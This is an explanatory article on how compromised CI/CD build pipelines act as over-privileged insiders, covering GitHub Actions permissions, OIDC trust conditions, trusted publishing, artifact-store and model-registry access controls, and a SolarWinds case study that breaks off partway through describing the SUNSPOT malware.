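# Compromised build pipelines as over-privileged insiders, and what narrower access would have prevented

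## What a build pipeline can reach and why it counts as an insider

A build pipeline is the automated system that tests, builds and releases software whenever its source changes. Engineers usually call it CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery, the two practices it automates. *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments*, a 2023 guide from the US government security agencies NSA and CISA, defines continuous integration as the frequent merging of code changes into a central repository where automated builds and tests run. Continuous delivery comes next and moves the changes to a testing or staging environment. Teams that train machine-learning models use much the same kind of pipeline to produce models.

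To do its work, a build pipeline has to read the source code, log in to other systems and write to the place from which users download the result. Whoever takes control of the pipeline gets that access, and often more, because many pipelines hold rights they do not need. Each known attack has to be examined separately to determine how much of the damage came from those unneeded rights and how much from rights the pipeline needed.

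### From a commit to a release

Suppose a developer fixes a bug in a web application and commits the change to a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting service whose pipeline product is GitHub Actions. The commit starts a workflow, which is a file in the repository that lists the jobs to run and the events that start the workflow. GitHub sends each job to a runner, the machine that runs the job's steps in order.

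The boundary between jobs matters more for security than the boundary between steps. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025), a proposal for tighter permissions in GitHub Actions, explains that each job gets its own instance of the runner and has to pass data to other jobs explicitly, whereas the steps inside a job share its files and secrets. A secret is a stored credential, such as a password, access key or signing key. Some steps are commands that the project's developers wrote into the workflow file. Others are "actions", reusable components that very often come from third parties.

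In the bug-fix example, one step copies the source onto the runner, another installs the libraries the application needs, and a third compiles and tests the code. Besides any secrets, the job holds a repository token, a temporary credential for the one repository that contains the workflow. The token's permissions cover 16 kinds of content, including code, packages, deployments and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). For most of these, the workflow's author can choose read access, write access or no access. The author can set these permissions for a whole workflow or for one job, but not for a single step. If the author declares any permission, the token gets no access to anything undeclared. If the author declares none, the repository's default applies, which, as Moazen and colleagues note, can include write access to most kinds of content.

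Once the tests pass, a release job packages the application and uploads it to an artifact store, which holds built packages, container images (programs bundled with what they need to run) and other files for download. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (Dhandapani, 2025) lists JFrog Artifactory, Nexus, Docker Hub and Amazon ECR as typical stores. It adds that many pipelines do not sign images, which leaves later stages without a check on where an image came from. A final job deploys the new version to the production servers.

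If the product is a trained model, the pipeline uploads it to a model registry, an artifact store for models that records versions and marks which one is in use. Promotion means marking a stored version as the one that production systems load. This changes what users get without altering any stored file, so a job that can promote but not upload can still put an old or rejected model into service.

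### Why the pipeline is an insider

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that the worst complication in a shared computer is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. They were thinking mostly of people at terminals, but the description also fits a pipeline well. A pipeline works under a machine identity, an account used by software instead of a person, and the artifact store accepts its uploads because the account is genuine. An intruder who gets code to run inside the release job therefore doesn't need to break a login. GitHub's *Compromised runners*, a documentation page on what such an intruder can do, equates the repository token with a user who has write access.

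An intruder's activity also doesn't stand out much. A busy release job uploads packages all the time, so one more upload is unlikely to raise an alarm. In November 2026, hijacked GitHub accounts were used to push a secret-stealing script into the main branches of many projects, and the change was quickly reverted after the pipelines ran it, according to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*. The pipelines ran the script as they would any new source, and *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that it ran in more than 1,800 repositories.

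In one respect, a build pipeline is a worse insider than most employees, because it carries out instructions from strangers in nearly every run. It installs dependencies, whose code may execute during installation or testing. It also runs third-party actions. In 2025, an intruder who had taken over one popular action, tj-actions/changed-files, could read the credentials of the jobs that used it. On a public project, the pipeline may also run changes proposed by anyone with an account.

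When a pull request from an outsider's copy of a repository starts a workflow in the ordinary way, GitHub gives the workflow read-only permissions and no secrets. Other triggers run workflows with the project's own privileges, so if such a workflow fetches and executes the outsider's code, the outsider gains those privileges. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (GitHub, 2026) calls this a common vulnerability. In June 2026, GitHub changed its standard checkout action to refuse by default to fetch such code under the triggers that attackers most often exploit.

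Projects that host their own runners face a further risk. GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that these machines do not necessarily start clean for each job, so untrusted code can compromise one persistently. It also warns that an organisation may schedule jobs from several repositories on the same machine. If a private repository uses such a runner, anyone who can fork the repository and open a pull request, generally anyone with read access, can compromise the runner's environment.

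Security vendors also use the insider comparison. *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026), for example, treats stolen pipeline credentials as an insider threat. But the screening and deterrence that organisations use on human insiders don't work on a pipeline, which has no grievances for a manager to notice and no job to lose, so defenders have to rely on controlling its access. A pipeline's duties are written down in a file, so it should be easier to say which rights a release job needs than which rights an accountant needs.

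### Reading secrets, writing artifacts, and changing who may do either

OWASP's *CICD-SEC-5: Insufficient PBAC (Pipeline-Based Access Controls)*, an entry in a widely used list of pipeline risks, describes how the machines that run pipelines read source code, fetch secrets from several kinds of storage, and create, alter and deploy artifacts. These kinds of access are worth considering separately because they can lead to different harms and are controlled by different settings.

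When an intruder reads a secret, the harm is usually to the systems the secret gives access to, and its extent depends on how much access the secret gives and for how long. The repository token is useless once its job ends, although GitHub points out that an intruder can automate the theft and use the token within a fraction of a second. A personal access token, which belongs to a user's account and which some workflows store as a secret, can last for months and cover many repositories. Some pipelines avoid storing long-lived keys by exchanging a job identity token for the access they need. This token is a short-lived signed statement of which repository, branch and workflow the job belongs to.

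A build pipeline that can publish artifacts may be dangerous even if it holds no secrets worth stealing, because an intruder can alter those artifacts and harm the people who download them without reading anything confidential. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the unauthorised release of information from its unauthorised modification for this reason. One altered package also goes to every customer, as happened when intruders tampered with SolarWinds' product on its build server in 2020.

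The power to change who may read secrets or write artifacts does no damage by itself, which is perhaps why it is easy to miss. It includes managing secrets and runners and editing an artifact store's access policy. An account that can edit that policy can grant itself the right to upload. GitHub (2025) made several of these powers available as separate permissions, so an administrator can let somebody manage runners without letting them manage secrets. But in March 2026 ordinary write access to a repository still included the right to manage its secrets, and GitHub (2026) announced in *What's coming to our GitHub Actions 2026 security roadmap* that it would end this. NSA and CISA ask for a similar division among staff. They say developers who check in source do not need the right to change the build environment, and build engineers do not need write access to the source.

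### Least privilege, excess rights and reach

The standard for judging a grant of access is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They also expected it to reduce unintended interactions between privileged programs and to leave fewer programs to check after someone misuses a privilege. It is one of their eight design principles, which they described as warnings, not absolute rules.

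If *H* is the set of rights a job holds and *N* is the set its task needs, its excess rights are *H* \ *N*, those it holds but does not need. The excess depends on what counts as the task. Moazen and colleagues give the example of a job that checks the style of documentation files in a pull request. One step copies the code and needs to read the repository. The next lists the files that the pull request changed and needs to read pull requests. A final step posts the job's findings and needs to write to pull requests. The developer has followed good practice and granted the job only two permissions, reading the repository and writing to pull requests. The job as a whole has no excess rights, but the step that lists files can also post reviews and approve or close pull requests, which it does not need to do. If the same job ran after an ordinary commit instead of a pull request, that step would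 need no permissions.

The danger also extends beyond the excess rights themselves, because an intruder can use some rights to get others. A job's reach is the rights it starts with and all those obtainable in this way. To find it, start with *R*₀ = *H*, let *R*ₙ₊₁ be *R*ₙ together with every right that somebody holding *R*ₙ could acquire, and continue until nothing new appears. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same regress with a question about an imaginary user: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on.

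A maintenance program might hold a GitHub token that lets it edit workflow files, perhaps to keep version numbers current, but gives it no right to read secrets. Anyone who steals the token can rewrite a workflow so that its next run sends its secrets to an outside server. GitHub acknowledges a version of this risk in its list of token scopes, where it notes that the scope for editing workflow files can expose a repository token with different rights. In its advice on secrets, GitHub says more directly that anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured there. Comparing the rights the program holds with those it needs would reveal no excess, because it does need to edit workflow files, yet that access puts every secret an edited workflow can call up within its reach.

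GitHub blocks the most direct form of this route. In an old forum thread, *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files*, stefanbuck reported that a job's own repository token could not push a changed workflow file, even with write permission for both code and Actions. An attacker therefore needs a different credential, such as a personal access token with the right scope. A project can also keep its most valuable secrets in a protected environment, which releases them to a job only after a reviewer approves.

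The distinction between direct access and reach may also explain why GitHub's documentation gives two answers about what a compromised action can access. GitHub writes in its security reference that the action would have access to all the secrets configured on the repository. In its account of compromised runners, the intruder can harvest the repository token and any secrets that the workflow refers to, which may be far fewer. The intruder finds this smaller set on the machine, but seems to need a further step, such as changing a workflow, to get the rest.

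Another such move went through the cache, a store of files that workflows keep between runs to save time. An intruder in a low-privilege workflow could plant files there and wait for a release workflow, which had publishing credentials, to load them. In June 2026, GitHub made the cache read-only for workflows with untrusted triggers. Before that, removing every permission from the low-privilege workflow's token did not close this path.

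### Four questions and three verdicts

To find out what narrower access would have changed in a particular incident, one needs to know four things:

1. Which right did the intruder use to do the harm?
2. Did the pipeline's task need that right?
3. Would a narrower grant have let the job finish?
4. What could the intruder still have done with the rights that remained?

The style-checking job shows how the answers can differ. Suppose an intruder takes over the action that lists changed files and uses it to approve a malicious pull request. This requires write access to pull requests, which the job needed but that step did not. GitHub doesn't offer permissions for single steps, so no narrower grant would have let the job finish as written. The developer could, however, have split the job in two and given write access only to the part that posts findings. Moazen and colleagues fairly object that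 splitting jobs makes workflows harder to design and maintain. Even after the split, the intruder could read the code and pass a false list of files to the second job.

A harm counts as *prevented* if the intruder could not have done it with only the rights that the task needed. It is *reduced* if it would still have occurred but on a smaller scale, with fewer secrets stolen, fewer systems or customers affected, or less time for the intruder to act. It is *unaffected* if the intruder relied on rights that the task required, or used a path that the grant does not govern. In the example, the false approval counts as prevented, given the split, and the reading of the code counts as unaffected. Each harm gets its own verdict because a single incident may well deserve more than one. The verdicts are not a measure of the victim's competence, since the narrower setting may not have existed at the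 time.

### What incident reports cannot show

Most evidence on real attacks comes from post-mortems, which cover only the failures that somebody discovered. They may miss an attacker who reverts a malicious change within minutes, and they usually omit intruders who got into a pipeline, found nothing useful and left. We therefore cannot use incident reports to estimate how often narrow permissions work, and a collection of them will over-represent pipelines with broad access.

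They also rest largely on the victim's own account. The victim holds the logs and has reasons to favour a particular version of events. The logs are often poor. GitHub conceded in its roadmap that after a pipeline compromise organisations often have limited insight into what ran, where data went and how the attack unfolded, and Dhandapani warns that weak logging can lead investigators to blame the wrong party. A statement that an intruder took no other secrets may mean only that nobody found evidence of further theft.

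Finally, the claim that narrower access would have prevented an attack is untested, because nobody reruns the attack against the same company with a narrower token. An intruder who was refused access might have given up or might have spent another week looking for a way around the refusal, and the incident report can't show which. "Prevented" is therefore a judgement only that narrower access would have blocked the route the intruder took.

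## How a pipeline's access to artifact stores and model registries can be narrowed

Whether narrower permissions would have blocked an intruder's route depends partly on which permissions the platform offers. Documentation is good evidence of this, because an access rule by design refuses whatever it does not cover, but it is poor evidence of how many teams use the rule or set it up correctly. It also goes out of date quickly. GitHub, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and npm, the JavaScript package registry, all changed relevant rules during 2026.

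A team can withhold credentials from jobs that don't need them, or configure the store to give each credential fewer permissions. Most of the 2026 changes concern the pipeline's credentials, while many of the stores' controls have been available for years.

### Keeping outside code away from release credentials

The steps of a job share its files and secrets, so a team that wants to protect a release credential has to keep it out of any job that runs third-party code. If one job installs a project's dependencies, tests the code, builds a package and uploads it, every dependency that runs during the job can read the upload credential. If the team moves the upload to a second job, which takes the finished package and runs nothing from it, the dependencies run on a machine that never held the credential.

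With the jobs split this way, an intruder in one of those dependencies can no longer steal the credential and publish with it later. But the intruder can still alter the package before the first job hands it over, and the second job will upload the altered copy. A provenance record, a signed statement of which pipeline built an artifact and from what source, would not expose the change, because it would still list the correct pipeline and source.

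Outsiders' pull requests call for the same division. A workflow run by the ordinary trigger, `pull_request`, gets no secrets because GitHub takes the workflow file from the proposed change, where an outsider can rewrite it. With `pull_request_target`, GitHub takes the file from the project's default branch. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that such a workflow can safely hold secrets and a writable token as long as it never executes the outsider's code. Developers tend to break this condition when testing the proposed code requires a secret, for example to download from a private registry. A safer design runs the tests in a workflow without secrets and passes only the results to a privileged workflow, which has to treat them as untrusted data.

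The checkout action blocks attempts to fetch outsiders' code, which prevents the most common form of this mistake, and GitHub (2026) extended this restriction to older versions of the action. The restriction does not cover code that a workflow fetches with an ordinary Git command or downloads as another workflow's output. GitHub also wrote a default policy that blocks `pull_request_target` only in public repositories with no applicable policy of their own, and set 2 December 2026 as the enforcement date.

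Another control is aimed at intruders with write access who edit a workflow file to extract secrets. In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview that lets administrators list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. GitHub checks the list before a run, so editing the workflow file does not bypass it.

Separate jobs may still write to shared storage, as they did with the Actions cache before GitHub made it read-only for untrusted triggers. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that a job that tries to save without permission now logs a warning and continues, while workflows that start after a commit or on a schedule can still save. Developers can restore the old behaviour by declaring it in the workflow, so the change does more to prevent oversights than bad decisions.

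*Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) recounts that GitHub made the repository token read-only by default in February 2023, but only for new organisations and repositories. Existing ones had to opt in, so an older project may still give write access to every job that doesn't declare its permissions. Teams have often used personal access tokens for work that the repository token cannot do. GitHub Apps, which are machine identities with their own permissions, are usually a narrower choice. GitHub added finer permissions for them on 13 October 2026, according to *GitHub Narrows App Permissions to Pull Teams Off Classic PATs* (Smith, 2026).

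### Secrets that wait for an approval

To use a protected environment's secrets, a job must name the environment in its configuration. If the environment requires approval, an intruder who adds its name to a test workflow can't get the secrets unless a reviewer approves the job.

How much protection required reviewers give depends on the settings. A GitHub administrator can name up to six people or teams as reviewers, but only one of them has to approve. A reviewer can also approve a job they started, unless an administrator has ruled that out. By default, administrators can also bypass the protection. On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only in public repositories, so a small company with private code may not have them.

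An environment can also admit only certain branches. For pull requests, GitHub used to check this rule against the source branch, whose name the contributor chooses. It now checks the rule against the reference on which the workflow runs, a change described in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). For `pull_request_target`, that reference is the default branch, so a rule that admits only the default branch does not block such a workflow, though a required reviewer still can.

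In March 2026, GitHub described secrets stored outside environments as belonging to a whole repository or organisation, and announced plans to bind each one to particular branches, environments or workflow files. Under that design, a modified workflow would receive no secret.

### Exchanging a job identity token for access

A stored key works for anyone who has it. With a job identity token, the cloud account decides afresh on each run whether to give the job access. With GitHub and AWS the exchange goes like this:

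1. The workflow's author gives the job permission to request a token. GitHub calls the permission `id-token: write`, although it gives no right to write to any resource.
2. A step requests the token. GitHub signs one that states, among other things, the repository, the branch or environment, the event that started the workflow and the intended recipient.
3. The step sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants. A role is a set of permissions that an approved person or program can take on for a limited time.
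4. AWS checks the signature, the recipient and the role's trust condition.
5. If everything matches, AWS returns temporary credentials, and the job uses them to upload its package.

BuiltWithCaffeine's *GitHub Actions OIDC* (2026) describes much the same process for Microsoft's cloud. The security of the process depends mostly on the fourth step. The trust condition usually checks the token's subject, a line of text that names the repository and either the branch or the environment. GitHub's examples for a placeholder repository, octo-repo, include strict and loose conditions that treat the same jobs quite differently.

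| Job that asks for the role | Loose condition: `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:*` | Strict condition: `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:environment:prod` |
|---|---|---|
| Release job in the `prod` environment | Accepted | Accepted |
| Test job on the main branch, outside any environment | Accepted | Refused |
| Job on a new branch, outside any environment | Accepted | Refused |
| Job for a pull request from within the repository, outside any environment | Accepted | Refused |
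| Job in another repository | Refused | Refused |

The table excludes workflows triggered in the ordinary way by a fork's pull request because GitHub gives them no job identity token.

However, an intruder who can create a branch can satisfy the strict condition by writing a job that names the `prod` environment, because the job's token will then carry the subject that AWS requires. Only the environment's own rules, which can restrict branches or require reviewers, can stop that job, and both GitHub and AWS recommend adding them. Without them, the strict condition gives little more protection than the loose one against anyone with write access.

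The difference between the two conditions matters even if the test job doesn't use AWS. TestLens' *OpenID Connect Support for Authenticating Workflows* (2026) describes a service that collects test results and can now accept a job identity token instead of the repository token. This is an improvement in some respects, since the new token gives no access to the repository. But a team that uses it has to let its test job request identity tokens, which also lets every dependency in that job request one, including one addressed to AWS. A malicious test library could then obtain the release role if that role has the loose condition, whereas the strict condition would block the request.

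AWS blocks the worst mistakes but makes a fairly loose condition easy to create. According to AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)*, AWS rejects a new or edited condition for GitHub that omits the subject or consists only of a wildcard. Such a condition would admit jobs from strangers' repositories. Checking the intended recipient would not keep them out, because GitHub's value for it is the same for every AWS customer, as Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* points out. AWS's web form requires an organisation but makes the repository and branch optional and treats a blank as any, so an administrator who enters only the organisation trusts every branch of every repository it has.

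Until 2026 the default subject contained only the names of the owner and the repository, so if an organisation gave up its name, a stranger could register it and create a repository whose tokens matched the old condition. For repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026, GitHub adds permanent numbers to the names (GitHub, 2026). Other repositories keep the old format until their owners opt in.

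The first version of this fix joined name and number with a hyphen, which GitHub names can also contain. A stranger could in principle have registered an account called octocat-123456, whose subject in the old format would have matched the new-format subject of an account called octocat with the number 123456. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes how the hyphen nearly defeated the fix. GitHub changed the separator to @.

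Administrators have also written loose conditions because they couldn't write the strict ones they wanted. The default subject names either a branch or an environment, never both. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, explains that AWS users who wanted to require both often used a wildcard instead. In February 2026, AWS (2026) began to let conditions test other statements in GitHub's token separately. According to GitHub, the token's statements include the triggering event, the account that started the run and the exact version of any shared workflow the job uses, though AWS supports only some of the token's statements.

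A trust condition determines only who may take on a role, while a separate permissions policy determines what the role can do. A new AWS role has no permissions until somebody attaches such a policy. If an administrator attaches one that grants full access to storage, the release job has excess rights however strict the trust condition is. An intruder inside the release job can also satisfy the condition just as the job does, and intruders have stolen job identity tokens from running jobs.

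### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing uses the same exchange, but with a package registry instead of a cloud account. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, introduced it in 2023. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow file may publish the package, and can also limit publishing to a specific environment. When a job presents a matching token, PyPI returns an upload credential that lasts 15 minutes.

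Other services have copied the idea. Arderne (2026), in *Trusted publishing for GitHub Actions*, describes a version for Trigger.dev, a platform that runs background tasks. This version refuses tokens from pull requests for production deployments and does not accept `pull_request_target` at all. Because the receiving service enforces these rules, they still apply if the project's own workflow has a mistake.

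At first, npm maintainers could define only one accepted publishing source per package. Teams with separate workflows for stable and test versions had to work around this or keep a long-lived token. GitHub removed the limit in September (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). Each configuration has its own criteria for repository, workflow and environment, and npm accepts a token that satisfies any one configuration. So a strict configuration for stable releases gives no protection if somebody has added a looser one that also allows direct publishing.

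Since May 2026, npm has also separated submitting a version from releasing it. With staged publishing, the pipeline uploads the package to a queue, and users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that a maintainer can limit a trusted workflow to staging, after which npm rejects its attempts to publish directly. An intruder with full control of that pipeline can then submit a malicious version but can't release it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of arrangement in 1975. They called it separation of privilege and gave the example of a lock that needs two keys.

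How much protection the approval gives depends on how well the maintainer inspects the package first. npm lets the maintainer download and examine the staged package but doesn't require this. It is also introducing batches in which one authentication can approve up to 100 packages. GitHub disables the approval button until a malware scan has finished, which prevents some careless approvals, but only when the scanner recognises the malware.

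Some older npm tokens skip two-factor authentication so that pipelines can use them, and anyone who steals one can bypass the queue and publish directly. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that these tokens will stop being able to publish directly around January 2027.

*Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026), written by a JavaScript package maintainer for the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, raises a more basic objection, that trusted publishing verifies who published a package but not whether that person meant to. In its example, from March 2026, an intruder tricked the maintainer of Axios, a very popular package, into installing malware, took over his browser sessions and published a malicious version. The post argues that trusted publishing would have marked that release as genuine, and calls for npm to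 require a second maintainer to approve releases of the most popular packages.

The objection holds for maintainers' computers, and staged publishing only partly answers it, because one maintainer's approval is enough and an intruder who controls that person's computer may be able to give it. An intruder who compromises the pipeline, however, has the pipeline's rights and not the maintainer's. If the pipeline can only stage releases, the intruder still needs a maintainer's approval to publish one.

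### Creating, overwriting and deleting in artifact stores

Once a job holds a valid credential, the store's permissions determine what it can do. An attacker who wants to harm users often gains more by overwriting an existing version than by creating a new one, because people already trust the existing version and may download it again without checking it.

Google Cloud Storage has a role that allows creating objects but not deleting them. Replacing an object requires both permissions, so a pipeline with only this role can add version 2.4 of a package but can't replace or delete version 2.3. Amazon's storage service, S3, has separate permissions for reading, writing and deleting, but its write permission covers both new files and replacements. Since late 2024, administrators have been able to close this gap with a rule that accepts an upload only if no file of that name exists.

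Write-once storage removes nearly everyone's right to alter a stored version. S3's Object Lock prevents the deletion of a locked version for a set period, and in its stricter mode even the account's owner cannot shorten that period. However, somebody with write permission can still upload a new version under the same name, and a server that requests the file by name alone will receive the new one. The lock guarantees that a clean copy survives for recovery, but users are protected from the replacement only if they request an exact version or the store refuses the second upload.

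Amazon's container image registry, ECR, lets an administrator make tags immutable, so that nobody can push a different image under an existing tag. But a job that can delete images may be able to remove the old image and reuse its tag, and a job that can edit the registry's settings can turn immutability off. A release job needs neither permission, though a clean-up job may need to delete images.

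On PyPI and npm, a publisher cannot replace a released file, even after deleting it, so an intruder tampering with a package has to publish a new version. This protects users who have pinned their version, but not those who automatically install the latest.

A team can narrow access further by path. For example, an S3 policy can let an application's release job write only to that application's folder. This works badly if every release must update a shared file called "latest", so the team may have to give each application its own file. Separate identities for reading and writing are perhaps the simplest measure. Production servers and test jobs mostly download, and if they use the release job's identity, an intruder on any one of them can replace the software that all the others run.

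### Registering a model and promoting it

A model registry needs separate rights for at least three actions: reading a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), registering a new version, and promoting a version. A test job usually needs to read weights, and a training pipeline usually needs to register versions. Whoever decides what customers get needs to promote them. npm separates staging from releasing in much the same way, but model registry products vary in how well they can separate these rights.

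Amazon SageMaker comes closest to separating permission to register a model from permission to approve it. Each model version in its registry has an approval status of pending, approved or rejected, and a team can make its deployment process wait for approval. Registering a version and updating its status require separate permissions, so a training job can be allowed to do the first but not the second. However, the registration request can also set the status, so a job that can only register versions could submit one as already approved unless the team's policy or deployment process prevents it.

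MLflow, a widely used open-source model registry, marks the version in use with an alias, a movable label such as "champion". In MLflow 2's built-in access control, a single edit permission on each registered model covers both adding versions and moving aliases, so a pipeline that can add a version can also change which version is in use. To prevent this, a team can keep two registered models, one for candidates and one for production, and let the training pipeline edit only the candidate model. A different identity then copies approved versions to the production model.

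On the Hugging Face Hub, a model is a Git repository, and software that doesn't specify a revision loads the newest state of the main branch. A pipeline that writes to that branch therefore registers a new version and promotes it in the same step. An owner can restrict an access token to chosen repositories, which protects other models but doesn't separate registration from promotion. One way to separate them is for the pipeline to propose new weights in a pull request that a person merges. Another is for production systems to load a pinned commit. Promoting a new version then requires changing those systems' configuration, which write access to the model repository doesn't allow.

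In all three cases, a team also has to check the storage behind the registry. A SageMaker entry, for example, points to a file in S3. Someone who can write to that storage directly may be able to replace the weights of an approved version without going through the registry, so the separation holds only if the storage is write-once or very few identities can write to it.

GitHub can require human approval for a promotion even where the registry has no approval step. The team puts promotion in a separate job, assigns that job to a protected environment and has the registry's cloud role trust only that environment. A reviewer must then approve each promotion. Reviewers can't tell whether a model is safe by reading its weights, as they might read a changed source file, so they have to rely on test scores. If the training pipeline also produced those scores, an intruder there can supply good ones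 for a bad model. It therefore makes sense to run the evaluation under a separate identity that can read the candidate model but cannot change it or its reported results.

### Checking a signature when a model loads

A signature lets the system that loads a model check the files itself. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a method for signing models. The signer computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for each of the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The loading system recomputes the hashes, verifies the signature and checks that the signer is the one it expects. If an intruder has altered any file after signing, the check fails.

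Signing models makes it possible to detect weights that an intruder has replaced directly in S3, bypassing the registry, because the intruder cannot produce a matching signature without the signer's credential. The loading system must refuse unsigned models and check that each signature comes from the expected signer. This doesn't help if the intruder controls the signing job. The check also accepts any old version with a genuine signature, so an intruder with permission to promote models could still put a withdrawn one back into service.

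Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, proposes that the controls on an outside artifact should grow with the power that the artifact will have. Brandes scores that power from 0 to 3, and scores three safeguards on the same scale: how exactly the organisation has identified the artifact, how tightly it controls the artifact's way in, and how quickly it can withdraw the artifact. Under this proposal, direct use is defensible only when every safeguard scores at least as high as the power. A model that brings its own code into production scores 3 for power, but a pinned revision scores only 2 for identity, so the model would also need something like a signature.

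The rule is useful because the weakest safeguard determines the result. But it relies on a 2 for identity balancing a 2 for power, and the scale can't establish that because its scores rank the levels without measuring the distance between them.

### From 720 combinations to eight

The effect of these controls can look enormous on paper. Imagine a pipeline of three jobs with four steps each. All of them share one identity, which can read, register and promote any of a company's 20 models. There are 12 steps, 3 rights and 20 models, so the number of combinations in which some step holds some right over some model is

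12 × 3 × 20 = 720.

Suppose that the first job checks the style of the code, the second tests a model and the third publishes a new version of it. The team gives each job its own identity. The style job gets no access to the registry. The four test steps may read one model, and the four publishing steps may register a version of the same model. That leaves

(4 × 1 × 1) + (4 × 1 × 1) = 8.

A person outside the pipeline now promotes models. The team has removed almost 99 per cent of the combinations of job, right and model. Before the change, an intruder in any job, even the style job that checked for stray spaces, held three rights over each of 20 models, or 60 in total. Now an intruder in the style job holds none, and an intruder in either of the other two jobs holds one.

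The risk has not necessarily fallen by 99 per cent. The count treats every combination as equally dangerous, but the right to promote the company's main product matters far more than the right to read an abandoned experiment. The count also depends on how the developer writes the jobs. Merging each job's four steps into one would cut the original count from 720 to 180 without improving security, because the steps of a job already share its credentials.

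Most importantly, the publishing job can still register a bad version of its model. Doing so takes only one of the original 720 combinations, and that one is among the eight that remain. If the company's production systems automatically load the newest registered version, the bad version reaches customers without anyone approving it. Narrower access then protects users of the other 19 models but not users of this one. If a person has to promote the version first, whether it reaches customers depends on whether that person notices the problem.

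### Costs

Narrow access takes work to set up and maintain. A team that splits a job has to pass files between the parts and keep several sets of permissions correct as the software changes. GitHub's cache restriction also slows some workflows unless the team adds another workflow to fill the cache.

Strict rules also break builds by refusing legitimate jobs whose details have changed. GitHub's move to permanent numbers in its tokens caused this problem for Microsoft's customers. In a notice reproduced in EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra*, Microsoft told organisations to migrate their trust conditions by late July 2026 to avoid mismatches. Even a repository that had worked for years could fail after being renamed, because GitHub would then issue its tokens in the new format. BuiltWithCaffeine advises administrators to validate the new condition before deleting the old one. GitHub's controls on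 who may start workflows have a trial mode that reports the runs a rule would have blocked but lets them proceed.

Approvals slow releases down, especially for small teams. A project with one maintainer can't have a second person approve anything. A company that requires approval for every release may need to fix an urgent fault while its only reviewer is asleep. Under this pressure, people widen an access condition to a wildcard, and once the release works they have little reason to narrow it again.

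Platforms can spare teams some of this work by making the narrow setting the default. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes between March and July 2026 tightened defaults instead of adding options. But a new default can break existing builds, so GitHub has often exempted older repositories. Their owners still have to opt in to read-only tokens and permanent repository numbers.

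## SolarWinds: a build server that altered the product

SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, sells Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor the servers, firewalls and printers on their networks. In 2019 and 2020, intruders in the company's network made its build system add a backdoor to Orion. SolarWinds' own release process then put the altered product on the site from which customers downloaded updates, so the intruders didn't need to tamper with that site. The case therefore depends mainly on who could make changes on the machine that compiled Orion, and tighter permissions on an artifact store have little bearing on it.

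### From first access to discovery

When and how the intruders first got in is uncertain. SolarWinds initially said that they compromised its development environment on 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). In May 2021 its chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, said they had been inside as early as January 2019, as ChannelE2E reported. In *Findings From Our Ongoing Investigations*, SolarWinds said they most likely got in through stolen credentials, an unknown flaw in another firm's software, or both. The company established that they took over an email account, used it to get into the accounts of selected staff, and reached the Orion development environment with employees' credentials.

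The intruders began with a harmless test. NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* describes a fragment of code, dated 12 September 2019, that only checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or 64-bit processor. Customers received the test changes in an October release of Orion, which showed the intruders that they could get code through SolarWinds' build and signing unnoticed.

In February 2020 they came back with two pieces of malware. SUNSPOT ran on the build server and inserted a backdoor, SUNBURST, into Orion. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm SolarWinds had hired, gives SUNSPOT's build time as 20 February. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the first affected releases from the same day. The tampered updates carried SolarWinds signatures made between March and May, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply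 Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems.

Two security firms came close to finding the backdoor. In July 2020 Volexity suspected a bad SolarWinds update on a client's network but thought it had too little evidence to report. About three months later, Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion and investigated it with SolarWinds, but they did not identify the cause. A third security firm, FireEye, discovered the attack because it was a victim. Its staff noticed that an employee seemed to have registered a second phone, called the employee and learned that someone else had registered it. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion, decompiled the product and told SolarWinds on 12 December 2020. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Russia denied involvement.

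### How SUNSPOT altered a build

SUNSPOT started whenever the build server booted, and gave itself a Windows privilege that let it read the memory of other programs. CrowdStrike found that it then worked as follows:

1. Every second, it looked for a running copy of MsBuild, the Microsoft tool that was compiling SolarWinds' products.
2. When it found one, it read from the tool's memory which project was being built, and went on only if the project was Orion.
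3. It checked that one particular source file was the version its makers expected, and that their replacement for the file was intact.
4. It saved a copy of the original and put the replacement in its place before the compiler read it.
5. It waited for MsBuild to finish, restored the original and deleted the spare copy.

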